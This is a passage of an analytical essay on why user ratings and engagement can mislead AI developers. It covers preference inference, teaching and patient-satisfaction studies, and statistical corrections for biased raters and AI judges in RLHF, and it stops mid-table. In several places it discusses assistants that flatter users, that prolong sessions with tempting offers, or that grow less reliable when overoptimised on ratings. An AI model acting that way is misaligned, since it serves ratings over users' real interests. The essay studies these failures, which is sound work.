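On average, the user wants 1/(1 − q) items and then sees another p/(1 − p) on impulse. Each wanted item brings a net gain of v − W, and each extra one costs W in lost time. So

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

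welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

A user who expects negative welfare doesn't visit. The table shows an invented case with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Wanted items | Extra items | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Stays interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0.5 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Harder to stop | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
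| Harder still to stop | 0.8 | 0.85 | – | – | 0 (no visit) | 0 |

The first two changes both lengthen the session from 6 items to 9, but one raises welfare to 7 and the other cuts it to 1. A platform that sees only session length can't tell them apart. If it keeps raising p, sessions lengthen until they reach 10 items, where welfare is zero. Beyond that point the user quits. A platform would not expect this if it took longer sessions as a sign of happier users.

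More moreish content can be better for users if it is also more enjoyable. Suppose v = 2 + 0.8p and q stays at 0.8. Welfare then rises from 5 at p = 0 to 6 at p = 0.5, before falling to zero near p = 0.9, while session length rises throughout. A chatbot that ends every answer with a tempting offer to say more could be on either side of the welfare peak.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms collect other data, even in small amounts, to learn what kind of content they have. In their model, only the reflective system decides whether to visit, so return visits provide information that session length does not. But a visit shows only that the user expects some benefit, and real users may open an app out of habit.

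The model also assumes that the reflective system's preferences are the user's actual ones. Sugden, who defended the man's impulse to go to the beach, would want a reason to accept this assumption, and session data can't provide one.

### Why behavior doesn't separate goals from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that this is a general problem. They describe a person as a goal R, which scores every action in every situation, and a *planner*, which turns the goal into behavior and includes all the person's biases:

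behavior = planner(R)

Even an observer who knew what the person would do in every situation couldn't recover R, because for any R, some planner produces exactly that behavior. Watching for longer wouldn't help, since this observer already knows all of the person's behavior.

For user ratings, the most important case is a pair of opposites. A rational planner picks the action with the highest score, and a perfectly perverse one picks the action with the lowest. If the perverse person's goal is −R, the two always behave identically:

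rational(R) = perverse(−R)

Suppose a user prefers a flattering answer to a candid one.

| User | Score of flattering answer | Score of candid answer | Picks | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with goal R | 1 | 0 | The highest score | Flattering |
| Perverse, with goal −R | −1 | 0 | The lowest score | Flattering |

To serve these users, an assistant should flatter the first and be candid with the second. But no number of ratings could show which user it had, so a developer can't tell from ratings alone whether to reverse their sign.

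Choosing the simplest explanation does little to distinguish the two users. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the goal and the planner. By this measure the two users are almost equally simple, because turning one into the other takes only two minus signs.

Some of the simplest explanations of a person's choices are useless, such as that the person wants nothing and just behaves as they do, or that they are rational and their only goal is to do exactly what they do. A believable explanation has to describe real biases in detail, including why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that this detail makes it longer than the useless ones. Their results also assume that explanations are written in a reasonable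 programming language, because someone could design a language in which any chosen explanation was short.

Without further assumptions, whatever an AI does for the person, they could have a goal for which the resulting loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

Nobody believes that users always choose the opposite of what they want. People constantly judge one another's goals and errors, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they did not get these beliefs from observation alone. They call these beliefs *normative assumptions*.

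Their example is a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and calls a bet from Bob, who has been playing confidently. She may want his money and be relying on her cards, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he will. These goals are opposites here. Knowing whether she had considered her cards or Bob's manner would help, but an observer who looked inside her head would still have to interpret what they saw.

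The perverse user is easy to dismiss because almost everyone makes the same assumption about them, but people disagree about whether liking flattery is a weakness or a preference.

### Measuring experience, or discarding bad choices

Economists usually infer how much people value something from their choices. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, call this inferred value *decision utility* and contrast it with *experienced utility*, how good or bad something feels. They imagine a patient with severe amnesia who has two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock and is indifferent between them, so an observer couldn't tell from his choices that one of them hurts him.

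People with normal memories can also choose more pain over less. In an experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, 32 people held a hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C. Although the extra time only added discomfort, 69% chose to repeat the longer trial. People seem to judge such an episode by averaging its worst moment and its end, with little regard for how long it lasted. Doctors found the same effect when they left the instrument in place for about an extra minute in half of 682 colonoscopy patients. Those patients later rated the procedure as less unpleasant.

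A rating at the end of a chat may therefore depend heavily on the last few messages. Even a hindsight rating can misjudge how an experience felt. Kahneman and colleagues instead propose to measure feelings as they happen and add them up:

total utility = ∫ u(t) dt

Here u(t) is how good or bad the person feels at time t. Because this measure doesn't come from choices, it can show that a choice was a mistake. It works better for cold water than for advice, because flattery feels good and adding up feelings during a conversation would favor it. Kahneman and colleagues also limit their theory to cases where a separate value judgment has already made experience the right standard.

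Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, keep choices as the standard but discard some of them. Roughly, they count x as better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available. If the choice changes with the time of day or how the options are presented, the rule ranks neither above the other.

To get more verdicts, they drop choices when other evidence suggests that the person misunderstood the options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step into traffic after looking only to the left. They evidently weren't paying attention to traffic on their right, so nobody concludes that they want to be hit by a car.

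This works well for the cake pans. Suppose a user picks the wrong answer, then picks the right one after measuring both pans. The two choices conflict, so together they don't show which answer the user wants. But if the user didn't know the pans' volumes the first time, the first choice is suspect and only the second counts.

But most users never measure the pans, so they never make a second choice. For people whose choices are nearly all suspect, such as those with dementia, Bernheim and Rangel suggest using the choices of similar people who do understand their options. For an AI developer, that would mean using the choices of informed raters, which is close to using expert judgment.

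The rule is less useful when the conflict isn't about facts. Suppose a user asks on Monday to be given blunt criticism of a draft on Tuesday, but on Tuesday would rather have praise. A developer could ask the user in advance which choice should count, but Bernheim and Rangel point out that the answer would be another choice made in advance, like Monday's, so it can't settle whether choices made in advance are better than choices made in the moment. Asking which answer should count would raise the same problem again, with no logical place to stop. Bernheim and Rangel would count both choices and accept that the two together don't clearly show which response is better for the user.

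### Whether there is a rational self to uncover

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to *preference purification*, the common practice of treating departures from rational choice as mistakes and reconstructing what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. They argue that it relies on a poor model of human psychology, in which a person is a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Kleinberg and colleagues' reflective system looks much like this inner agent, because it plans ahead and correctly predicts its own welfare.

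The user with the draft, who felt brave on Monday and nervous on Tuesday, shows why the objection matters. If a developer tried to remove the effects of both moods, there might be no fact left about how much bluntness the user "really" wants.

In *On the Econ within*, Hausman (2016) questions each of three criticisms he identifies in Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden's paper: that psychology gives no basis for purified preferences, that there is little evidence about what those preferences are, and that policy should make it easier for people to choose rather than try to satisfy purified preferences. In their reply, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), they argue that Hausman's defense also relies on an inner rational agent.

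A more modest kind of purification might avoid the objection. It could leave in place a user's wish for bluntness before a deadline and comfort after a rejection, and correct only the errors made within each situation. We can also identify a conflict between someone's aims and beliefs without assuming a hidden self, as when a baker who wants the batter to fit picks a pan that is too small, believing it is big enough.

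But some conflicts have more than one reasonable solution. A user who has never decided how much accuracy to give up for comfort may have no exact trade-off for anyone to discover. The objection is therefore strongest against a developer who claims to have calculated that trade-off, and weakest against one who corrects a mistake about volume. Sugden himself accepts corrections of factual errors, as in the case of Norma and the boxes of fruit.

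### Teaching a model about biases

In computer science, inferring goals from behavior is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. The usual approach assumes that people choose what is best for them, apart from random mistakes. But people's biases are systematic, so some researchers include them in the model of how people choose.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, modeled people who may hold false beliefs and may give in to temptation. In their model, a person can value a reward d days away at 1/(1 + d) of its full worth. This person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, because waiting a day makes the $110 worth only $55 to them. But they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, because today those are worth $3.44 and $3.23 to them.

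In one test, a simulated person ate at a donut store twice and at a vegetarian café once. A model that didn't account for temptation inferred that the person preferred donuts. Evans and colleagues' model gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café but sometimes gave in when passing the donut store. In a related experiment, 120 people judged similar walks after being told that the walker had previously favored the café, and they rated explanations based on temptation as the most plausible.

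This is a real improvement, but Evans and colleagues chose in advance which biases to include in the model and how likely to make each one. They compared its output with people's judgments, so the model may contain the same assumptions people make about what counts as temptation. The 59% figure is also not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

In *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, Peysakhovich (2019) tested what happens when the model of the bias is wrong. His simulated person chooses between a donut and a kale smoothie. The impulsive system scores the donut 1 and the smoothie 0, while the reflective system scores them −1 and 1. Resisting the donut subtracts c from the smoothie's value, so the smoothie is worth 1 − c overall and the donut −1. The person takes the smoothie only if c is 2 or less.

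Peysakhovich set c to 5 and placed the person on a grid with both snacks. The person ate the donut when it was close but took a detour around it when starting farther away. Under a model that assumed rational choice, the person appeared to like donuts, so an assistant using that model might have offered one. The correct two-system model showed that only the impulsive system liked them.

Even then, Peysakhovich had to specify how much each system valued the future and give the models a large number of simulated walks. The two-system model had two versions, which differed in whether the impulsive system foresees later self-control. When he applied each version to data from the other, only one still ranked the snacks correctly. A developer studying real users wouldn't know which version was right.

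More recent work has extended such models to more human limits. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) deals with limited attention. The practical reason it gives is that AI agents trained only with other AI agents do poorly with people, especially on cooperative tasks.

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study people who are still learning what works. They prove that an observer can infer such a person's goals in some cases and that no method can guarantee this in others. In all of these cases, they assume that the person's choices improve over time. This assumption is reasonable for someone learning to bake, but not for someone who never finds out that a chatbot's answers were wrong.

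Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, ask whether an observer who sees only a user's choices can tell if the user is biased. The user repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates. In one version, a biased user recognizes a success with probability u and mistakes a failure for a success with probability v. An option with a true success rate of μ then seems to succeed at the rate

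ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

Suppose an assistant is right 40% of the time, and its user recognizes every right answer but mistakes half the wrong ones for right. To the user, the assistant seems right 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 70% of the time. Biechy and colleagues proved that this user's choices look exactly like those of an unbiased user whose assistant is right 70% of the time, however long the observer watches. If the user misjudged every answer, the best assistant would look like the worst, and the user would come to prefer the least reliable one.

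Their observer never learns whether the answers were right. A developer who checked them independently would know whether the true figure was 40% or 70%, and so could tell the two users apart.

Confirmation bias is easier to detect because it grows with the user's confidence. Biechy and colleagues proved that an observer can reveal it by making an option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user stops choosing the option, while a biased user who was already confident in it discounts the failures and keeps choosing it. This test can miss a bias that doesn't depend on confidence.

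Using this test on real people would mean giving them bad answers on purpose. A developer could instead show users proof that some earlier answers were wrong and see whether they change their minds. That might reveal the same bias without misleading anyone, but the theorem does not cover this method.

### What has to come from outside the choices

In the earlier formula for ratings, r = q + 2s, q is an answer's reliability and s is its flattery. The same ratings could come from users who want only reliability but are misled by flattery, or from users who knowingly enjoy flattery twice as much as they value reliability. Subtracting 2s would correct the first group's mistake but override the second group's taste, so a developer needs something besides the ratings to decide whether to subtract it.

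A developer could check the answers, show users which ones were wrong, and let them choose again. Users who switched had probably made a mistake, and those who stuck with the flattering answer may really have wanted it. This interpretation assumes that informed choices should count for more than uninformed ones. Most people would accept that assumption, but Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that choices alone can't establish it.

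It also doesn't help the user with the draft, who knew all the facts on both days. A developer has to choose a default here, such as following the user's earlier instruction until the user explicitly withdraws it. That rule favors what the user wanted on Monday, so the developer should tell users about it and make it easy to change.

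## Ratings against later results in teaching and medicine

Universities have collected student ratings since the 1920s, and American hospitals routinely survey their patients. Both also record results, such as grades in later courses, readmissions and deaths. Researchers can use these records to test whether the help people rate highly is good for them.

### Ratings and later grades

The US Air Force Academy provides an unusually clean test because its students cannot choose their professors in required courses. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) uses the academy's records on 10,534 students who attended between 2000 and 2007. The academy spreads women and athletes evenly across classes but otherwise assigns students at random. All introductory calculus classes follow the same syllabus and take the same exams. Each professor marks one question for every student, so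 lenient grading can't explain why one professor's students score higher. Students in every major must then take courses that build on calculus, such as aeronautics.

Carrell and West estimated each professor's *value added*, meaning how far students' grades were above or below what their backgrounds predicted, in both calculus and the later courses. In both cases, having a professor one standard deviation better than average raised a student's grades by about 0.05 standard deviations. Professors who did well on one measure tended to do worse on the other, though this link was weak enough to be due to chance.

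The table shows how value added differed, in standard deviations, between professors whose average ratings were one point apart.

| What students rated | Value added in calculus | Value added in later courses |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, well-organized instruction | +0.51 | −0.46 |
| Value of questions and problems raised | +0.70 | −0.59 |
| Knowledge of the material | +0.56 | −0.44 |
| The course as a whole | +0.49 | −0.39 |
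| Amount learned | +0.59 | −0.47 |
| Effectiveness in helping the student learn | +0.54 | −0.45 |

Students gave higher ratings to professors who raised their calculus grades and lower ratings to those who prepared them better for later courses. All six results for later courses are negative, but only three are significant at the 5% level. The effect on any one student is also small, since a difference of 0.47 standard deviations in value added changes later grades by only about 0.02 standard deviations. A university that relied on the ratings could still seriously misjudge whom to promote, because the professor who ranked last in preparing students for later courses ranked sixth in ratings.

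Carrell and West more cautiously call ratings "poor predictors" of later achievement in the summary of their 2008 working paper. That summary covers all the subjects they studied, whereas the published table covers only calculus, where professors had the least control over grades. The negative link is therefore well measured for calculus but may not hold for other subjects.

The professors see the exam in advance, so some may coach students for it at the expense of deeper understanding. Students of less experienced professors did better in calculus but worse later, perhaps because those professors kept more closely to the tested material. But students with disappointing calculus grades may also have worked harder afterward, in which case their professors would get credit for the students' own effort.

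*Evaluating students' evaluations of professors* (Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari, 2014) found a similar pattern at Bocconi University in Milan, which had randomly assigned one year's students to classes in each compulsory course. Braga and colleagues judged the teaching in 230 classes by how the students did in their other compulsory courses that term and afterward. Teaching that was one standard deviation more effective got ratings about half a standard deviation lower, enough to move a teacher from the middle of the ratings to the 31st percentile. Teachers whose students did well on the course's own exam got higher ratings, even though students filled in the forms before taking it. To check whether students were making up for earlier bad grades, Braga and colleagues accounted for those grades and got similar estimates of effectiveness.

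At both institutions, the course's own exam was as misleading as the ratings. A university that judged teachers by exam results instead of ratings would still have favored many of the wrong ones, because the exam is only a proxy for lasting knowledge.

### Why students mark down good teaching

Students may not realize how much they are learning. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) tested this with 149 physics students at Harvard in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*. Each student attended one polished lecture and one active class, in which small groups tried to solve problems before the instructor explained them. Both methods used the same handouts and solutions, and the two instructors swapped methods between topics. After each class, students rated how much they felt they had learned, then took a 12-question test written by someone who had not seen the teaching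 materials.

Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active class but rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. They therefore gave higher ratings to the method that taught them less, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the students who learned more gave lower ratings. Because they took the test immediately, the result also shows that they misjudged what they had just learned, not only what would prove useful later.

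Of the 17 students interviewed, 15 called the active classes disjointed and 14 described frustration or confusion. They seem to have taken their struggle as a sign that the teaching wasn't working. Students felt they had learned more when they thought the instructor was effective, by which they mostly meant clear, organized and smooth. Once Deslauriers and colleagues took this into account, the teaching method made no detectable difference to how much students felt they had learned. Students who already knew more physics were better judges of their own learning.

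Braga and colleagues have a different explanation, in which students aren't mistaken about anything. In their model, students rate a teacher higher the better their grade is, and lower the harder they had to work for it. Coaching for the exam gives everyone the same grade with no effort, while with real teaching grades rise with effort, which is harder for weaker students.

Suppose coaching gives every student a grade of 6. With real teaching, a student's grade equals their effort e, but that effort lowers their satisfaction by e²/(2a), where a is their ability. The student is then most satisfied by choosing e = a.

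| Ability | Grade with real teaching | Cost of effort | Satisfaction with real teaching | Satisfaction with coaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 16 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 6 |

The student with ability 10 gets a much better grade from real teaching but still prefers coaching, because earning the extra 4 points takes 5 units of effort. In line with the model, ratings at Bocconi matched effectiveness better in classes with more high-ability students. Students also gave lower ratings on cold and rainy days, which suggests the ratings partly reflected how they felt at the time.

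The two explanations have different remedies. Showing the Harvard students their test scores might correct their mistake, but the student in the table already knows the grade and would still choose coaching. A university that overrules that student has to argue that lasting knowledge is worth the effort, either because the student will later be glad to have it or because other people benefit.

### The average across many courses

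Across many courses, students' ratings of teachers seem to be nearly unrelated to how much the students learn. *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* (Uttl, White and Gonzalez, 2017) combined 97 studies, each comparing several classes taking the same course. The average correlation between a teacher's ratings and students' achievement was 0.23, but small studies had inflated it. Many covered ten classes or fewer, and some reported correlations of around 0.9, while the large studies found little or no correlation. A small study needs a large correlation to reach statistical significance, and journals prefer to publish significant results.

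Correcting for this reduced the correlation to about 0.1, so ratings accounted for about 1% of the variation in achievement. In the 34 studies that adjusted for students' earlier knowledge or ability, the corrected estimates ranged from −0.06 to 0.08. Uttl and colleagues conclude that students do not learn more from highly rated professors. The data can't rule out a weak link in either direction, but they contradict an influential 1981 analysis that put the correlation at 0.43.

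These studies measured achievement in the course students were rating, so they don't test whether the link turns negative later. They do suggest that the positive link with same-course results at the Air Force Academy and Bocconi doesn't hold everywhere.

### Satisfied patients

The best-known warning about patient ratings is *The Cost of Satisfaction* (2012), by Fenton and colleagues. They used a national survey in which 51,946 American adults rated their health care overall and said how often their doctors listened, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them. Compared with the least satisfied quarter, the most satisfied quarter spent 8.8% more on health care the following year and had 12% higher odds of being admitted to hospital.

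Fenton and colleagues also had death records for 36,428 of these people. The most satisfied quarter had a 26% higher death rate after adjusting for age, illness, earlier spending and other differences (hazard ratio 1.26, 95% confidence interval 1.05 to 1.53).

Satisfaction may not have caused any of these deaths. Seriously ill people see their doctors more often and may come to appreciate them more, and a survey can't fully measure how ill someone is. When Fenton and colleagues excluded the people in the worst health, the hazard ratio rose to 1.44, which counts against the simplest version of this objection. But in data from the same survey, Xu and colleagues (2015) found the link only for deaths that medical care could not have been expected to prevent. That is hard to explain if satisfied patients were dying because their doctors had neglected treatable illnesses, though it doesn't rule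 out harm from unnecessary treatment. More than half of the respondents also moved to a different quarter of the satisfaction scale within a year, so a single survey is a poor record of someone's care.

Studies of hospitals often find that higher patient ratings go with better results. Glickman and colleagues (2010) examined the records of 6,467 heart attack patients at 25 American hospitals. Patients were less likely to die in the hospitals with higher satisfaction scores, even after the researchers allowed for how closely each hospital followed treatment guidelines. Boulding and colleagues (2011) found that hospitals with more satisfied patients had fewer readmissions within 30 days for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia.

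These results don't directly contradict Fenton and colleagues, who compared individual patients rather than hospitals. They also don't show that pleasing patients saves lives, because a hospital with enough good nurses may get both higher ratings and fewer deaths.

### When the cost comes first

Ratings seem most likely to mislead when good help feels bad at first and its benefits come later. The Harvard students felt the struggle during class, before they had any evidence that it was working. Bad news can also make ratings misleading. Weeks and colleagues (2012) surveyed 1,193 people receiving chemotherapy for advanced lung or colorectal cancer. The chemotherapy was very unlikely to cure them, but most did not understand this, and those who rated their doctor's communication most highly were more likely to be wrong. Some doctors may have earned good ratings by sounding hopeful, but patients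 who expected a cure may also have felt more grateful to their doctors.

In a hospital, much of what patients like is also good care. A nurse who responds quickly makes a patient more comfortable and may notice a complication sooner. A clear explanation of which pills to take at home is also welcome and useful. This could be why patient satisfaction and survival are correlated in hospitals.

The same difference could arise with AI. A thumbs-down may underrate a tutor that gives a hint instead of an answer, while an assistant that gives clear, correct instructions for taking a medicine may fully merit its high ratings.

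### What universities and hospitals changed

Ratings can discourage good teaching. According to research that Deslauriers and colleagues cite, about a third of instructors who try active teaching go back to lecturing, many because students complain.

Deslauriers and colleagues tried changing students' expectations instead. Near the start of an active physics course, the instructor spent 20 minutes explaining why a smooth lecture can create a false feeling of learning. By the end of the semester, over 65% of students said they felt significantly better about the effectiveness of active learning, and 75% said the talk had helped. Without a comparison class, nobody can tell how much of the improvement would have come from experience alone, and the students' reports don't show whether they learned more. Deslauriers and colleagues also recommend an early exam to give students direct evidence of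 their progress.

Other responses limit the influence of ratings. Uttl and colleagues say that universities focused on learning may need to give them little or no weight. The University of Kansas cited their analysis as an urgent reason for reform in *It's time to change the way we evaluate teaching*. In 2018, an arbitrator ordered Ryerson University in Canada to stop using student ratings to measure teaching effectiveness in decisions on promotion and tenure. There is little evidence so far on whether such changes improve learning.

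In October 2012, Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, began tying a small part of hospitals' pay to measures that included patient surveys. It later removed the survey questions about pain control from the payment formula because doctors feared that they encouraged opioid prescribing. Papanicolas and colleagues (2017) found that patients' ratings had improved modestly but saw no evidence that the payments were responsible. Figueroa and colleagues (2016) found no sign that the program had reduced deaths.

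## Using several signals when they disagree

Later grades showed that the ratings at the Air Force Academy and Bocconi were misleading, but a developer can't wait years to learn how every answer turned out. It can check a small sample thoroughly, by asking experts or following up with users, and use the results to correct a much larger number of easily collected ratings. A handful of checks may show whether better answers tend to get higher ratings. Measuring how far off the ratings are takes more checks, and training on the corrected ratings requires checking repeatedly.

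### Which way the ratings point

In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate how often observers make mistakes when nobody knows the right answers, and applied the method to patient records. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains that the model assumes each observer has fixed error rates and that, for any given true answer, observers make their mistakes independently.

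On yes-or-no questions, someone who is right 20% of the time is as informative as someone who is right 80% of the time, because a developer can reverse all their answers. Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, measure the quality of a crowd by the average of

(2p − 1)²

where p is each rater's chance of being right. This gives 0.36 for both raters and 0 for someone who flips a coin. The number of raters needed per question is inversely proportional to this quality, so a crowd that is right 60% of the time, with a quality of 0.04, needs about nine times as many.

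Agreement among raters can't show whether to reverse their answers. Two independent raters who are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of questions, since both are right on 64% and both wrong on 4%. Two who are each right 20% of the time also agree on 68%. Karger and colleagues therefore have to assume that raters are right more often than not on average, because otherwise, they point out, a crowd that was always wrong would look perfect. This assumption can fail when users trust the less reliable answers.

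Checked cases quickly show whether a rater is usually right or usually wrong. Suppose a rater is right either 80% or 20% of the time, and both are equally likely at first. Each mistake multiplies the odds of the 20% figure by four, and each correct verdict divides them by four. The odds therefore depend only on the number of mistakes minus the number of correct verdicts. After eight mistakes and three correct verdicts, that difference is five, so the odds are 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1, that the rater is usually wrong.

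A rater who is right 20% of the time would typically reach five net errors after about eight checks. Weaker tendencies take much longer to detect. If the question is whether a rater is right 55% or 45% of the time, each net error shifts the odds by a factor of only 11/9, and reaching similar odds would take about 350 checks.

A few checks by the developer can be enough even when most raters are unreliable or working together. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) describes a method that looks for large groups of raters who agree with one another. If at least 20% of raters are reliable, there can be at most five separate groups of that size. The developer rates some items itself and keeps the group that best matches its own ratings. The number of items it has to rate depends on the accuracy it wants but not on the size of the dataset.

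This works only if the reliable raters make independent errors, which AI judges often don't. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges provided only as much evidence as about 3.5 independent ones, because their errors had an average correlation of 0.21. The correlation was 0.56 among the most accurate judges. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four AI judges graded 50 medical answers for appropriate uncertainty. All four were more lenient than the stricter of the clinicians. GPT-5.5 was too lenient 16 times and too strict once. Adding judges with the same bias would only make a wrong verdict look more certain.

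A real rater's error rate may also vary with the kind of question. The same user might be right about most cake pans and wrong about most of their own quarrels, so a developer should check separately for each kind of question whether the user's votes tend to be right or wrong. Reversing a vote also helps only with interpreting existing answers. As the earlier flattery example showed, a model trained to get low ratings can become less reliable as well as less flattering.

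### How far off the ratings are

To measure the size of the error, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine many predictions with a few trusted measurements. For an average, their formula is

corrected estimate = average prediction on unchecked answers − average of (prediction − truth) on checked answers

Suppose a developer uses ratings to predict how likely each of 10,000 answers is to be right, and the predictions average 80%. Experts then check 200 other answers, drawn at random from the same source. The predictions for these average 78%, but only 60% are right. The predictions are 18 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 answers is 80 − 18 = 62%.

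The same calculation can be written as 60 + (80 − 78). The checks alone would give 60%, and the ratings add only 2 points, because the unchecked answers were rated 2 points higher than the checked ones.

The ratings can also make the estimate more precise. With n checked and N unchecked answers, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of (prediction − truth) / n + variance of predictions / N)

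The table shows the margin in this example if the predictions have a standard deviation of 20 points.

| Information used | Correlation between predictions and truth | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 checks alone | – | ±6.8 points |
| Checks and ratings | 0.6 | ±5.6 points |
| Checks and ratings | 0 | ±7.3 points |
| Checks and ratings | −0.3 | ±8.1 points |

Even with a correlation of 0.6, ratings on 10,000 answers are worth only about 94 more checks. Using useless or inverted ratings makes the estimate less precise than ignoring them. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) avoids this with a version that adjusts to the quality of the predictions, so bad ones have little influence.

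The basic formula also assumes that the checked answers are representative of the unchecked ones. If experts check only the answers users complained about, the error they find may not apply to the rest. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) corrects for this by giving more weight to checked answers of the kinds that are common among the unchecked ones. This weighting can't correct for kinds of answers that nobody checked.

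The recorded outcomes used as checks may also be wrong. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) examined 336 experiments in which companies had compared two versions of a web page and a catalog had named a winner. In 44% of them, the winner's lead was not statistically significant. An AI judge agreed more closely with the full list of winners than with the significant ones alone, perhaps because the judge's answers and the catalog both reflect the same folk wisdom about web design. A developer who used that catalog to correct an AI judge could instead confirm a bias shared by the judge and the catalog.

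### Why the correction wears out

The 18-point correction applies to the answers the model wrote before training. Suppose the developer trains the model on the ratings, and the average prediction rises from 80% to 92%. Subtracting the same 18 points would put reliability at 74%, an apparent gain of 12 points. But if experts check 200 new answers and find that only 58% are right when the ratings predict 91%, the error has grown to 33 points. Subtracting 33 points from 92% puts reliability at about 59%, slightly lower than the 62% before training.

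The error grows because training favors any answer whose rating is too high. The new answers also differ from those the developer checked. Subtracting 18 points from every rating would not have helped, because it would have left their order unchanged.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested whether fresh data solves this. In each of four rounds, they collected new preferences on the latest model's answers to 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model and trained the language model again. They used a larger reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. The gap between the trained reward and the true one shrank but never closed, and most methods gained little after the third round. Keeping the preferences from all earlier rounds worked much better than using only the latest.

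In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) measured how much expert time such updates can save. They trained one model to write short stories and another to plan AI safety experiments. A cheap grader scored the work, and a stronger AI model stood in for the expert. On stories, training on the cheap grader alone achieved 8% of the gain from training directly on the expert's scores; on research plans, it achieved 39%.

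When Ye and Benton regularly retrained the cheap grader on fresh expert feedback, they got about 80% of the possible gain on stories with up to 20 times fewer expert judgments, and all of it on research plans with 10 times fewer. The expert's written reasons mattered, because a grader trained only on the scores began to mislead the story model within 200 training steps of each update.

Spending expert time on the answers where the cheap grader and the expert disagree most may be no better than checking answers at random. When Ye and Benton chose examples for the grader's instructions this way, they worked no better than randomly chosen ones. A developer can also use random checks to estimate reliability without further correction.

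Limits on optimization give a developer time to notice a problem. In some experiments, Ye and Benton had the expert grade about 100 samples every 50 steps and stopped when the scores fell, because they found the damage hard to reverse. But an expert who shares the users' blind spot would not notice anything wrong, even with more frequent grading.

A developer can also hold one signal out of training, such as the verdicts of a separate expert panel, and use it only to test finished models. Even this signal loses some value if the developer uses it to choose among many models. Suppose 20 models are each right 60% of the time, and the panel checks 200 answers from each. The highest-scoring one will typically score six or seven points above the average by luck alone, so the developer should test that model again on new answers.

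### Training on several signals at once

In Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, the correction is part of each training step. The method compares how human and AI labels on the same examples would change the model, and treats the difference as an estimate of the AI labels' bias. With few human labels this estimate is noisy, so the method applies only part of the correction. The ideal share is roughly

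B² / (B² + S/n)

where B is the size of the bias, n is the number of human labels in the step, and S is the noise in each human label that the AI labels don't help to remove. The share approaches 1 when the bias is large or human labels are plentiful.

Frankel and colleagues tested this by training reward models on about 78,000 comparisons. People labeled 5% of them, and an AI model labeled the rest. The table shows how often the reward models agreed with people on new comparisons.

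| AI labeler's agreement with people | Human labels only | All labels pooled | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% | 71% |

Simply pooling the labels did harm once the AI labeler agreed with people only 66% of the time. The corrected version did best in every row. In the last row, the AI labeler agreed with people half the time, so its labels should give the model no information about their preferences. The 5-point gain over human labels alone in that row probably has another cause, such as steadier training. Frankel and colleagues did not test a labeler that was wrong more often than right, which is the case that matters for an inversion. Their method never gives AI labels a negative total weight, so at best it would ignore inverted ones.

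In another experiment, a model trained on grade-school math problems. A program checked the answers to 5% of the problems, and a less reliable reward model scored the rest. After training, the model solved 72.1% of new problems, or 75.2% when the program had checked 30% of the training problems.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) combined user and expert signals at Meta. Users of Meta's assistant can put a heart on an answer, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict these hearts. They added it to reward models for helpfulness and safety, which had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and were trained on expert annotators' judgments. They then compared three versions of the assistant, each on about a million real prompts.

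| Weight on hearts | Hearts per 100,000 answers | Helpfulness score | Safety violations in tests | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
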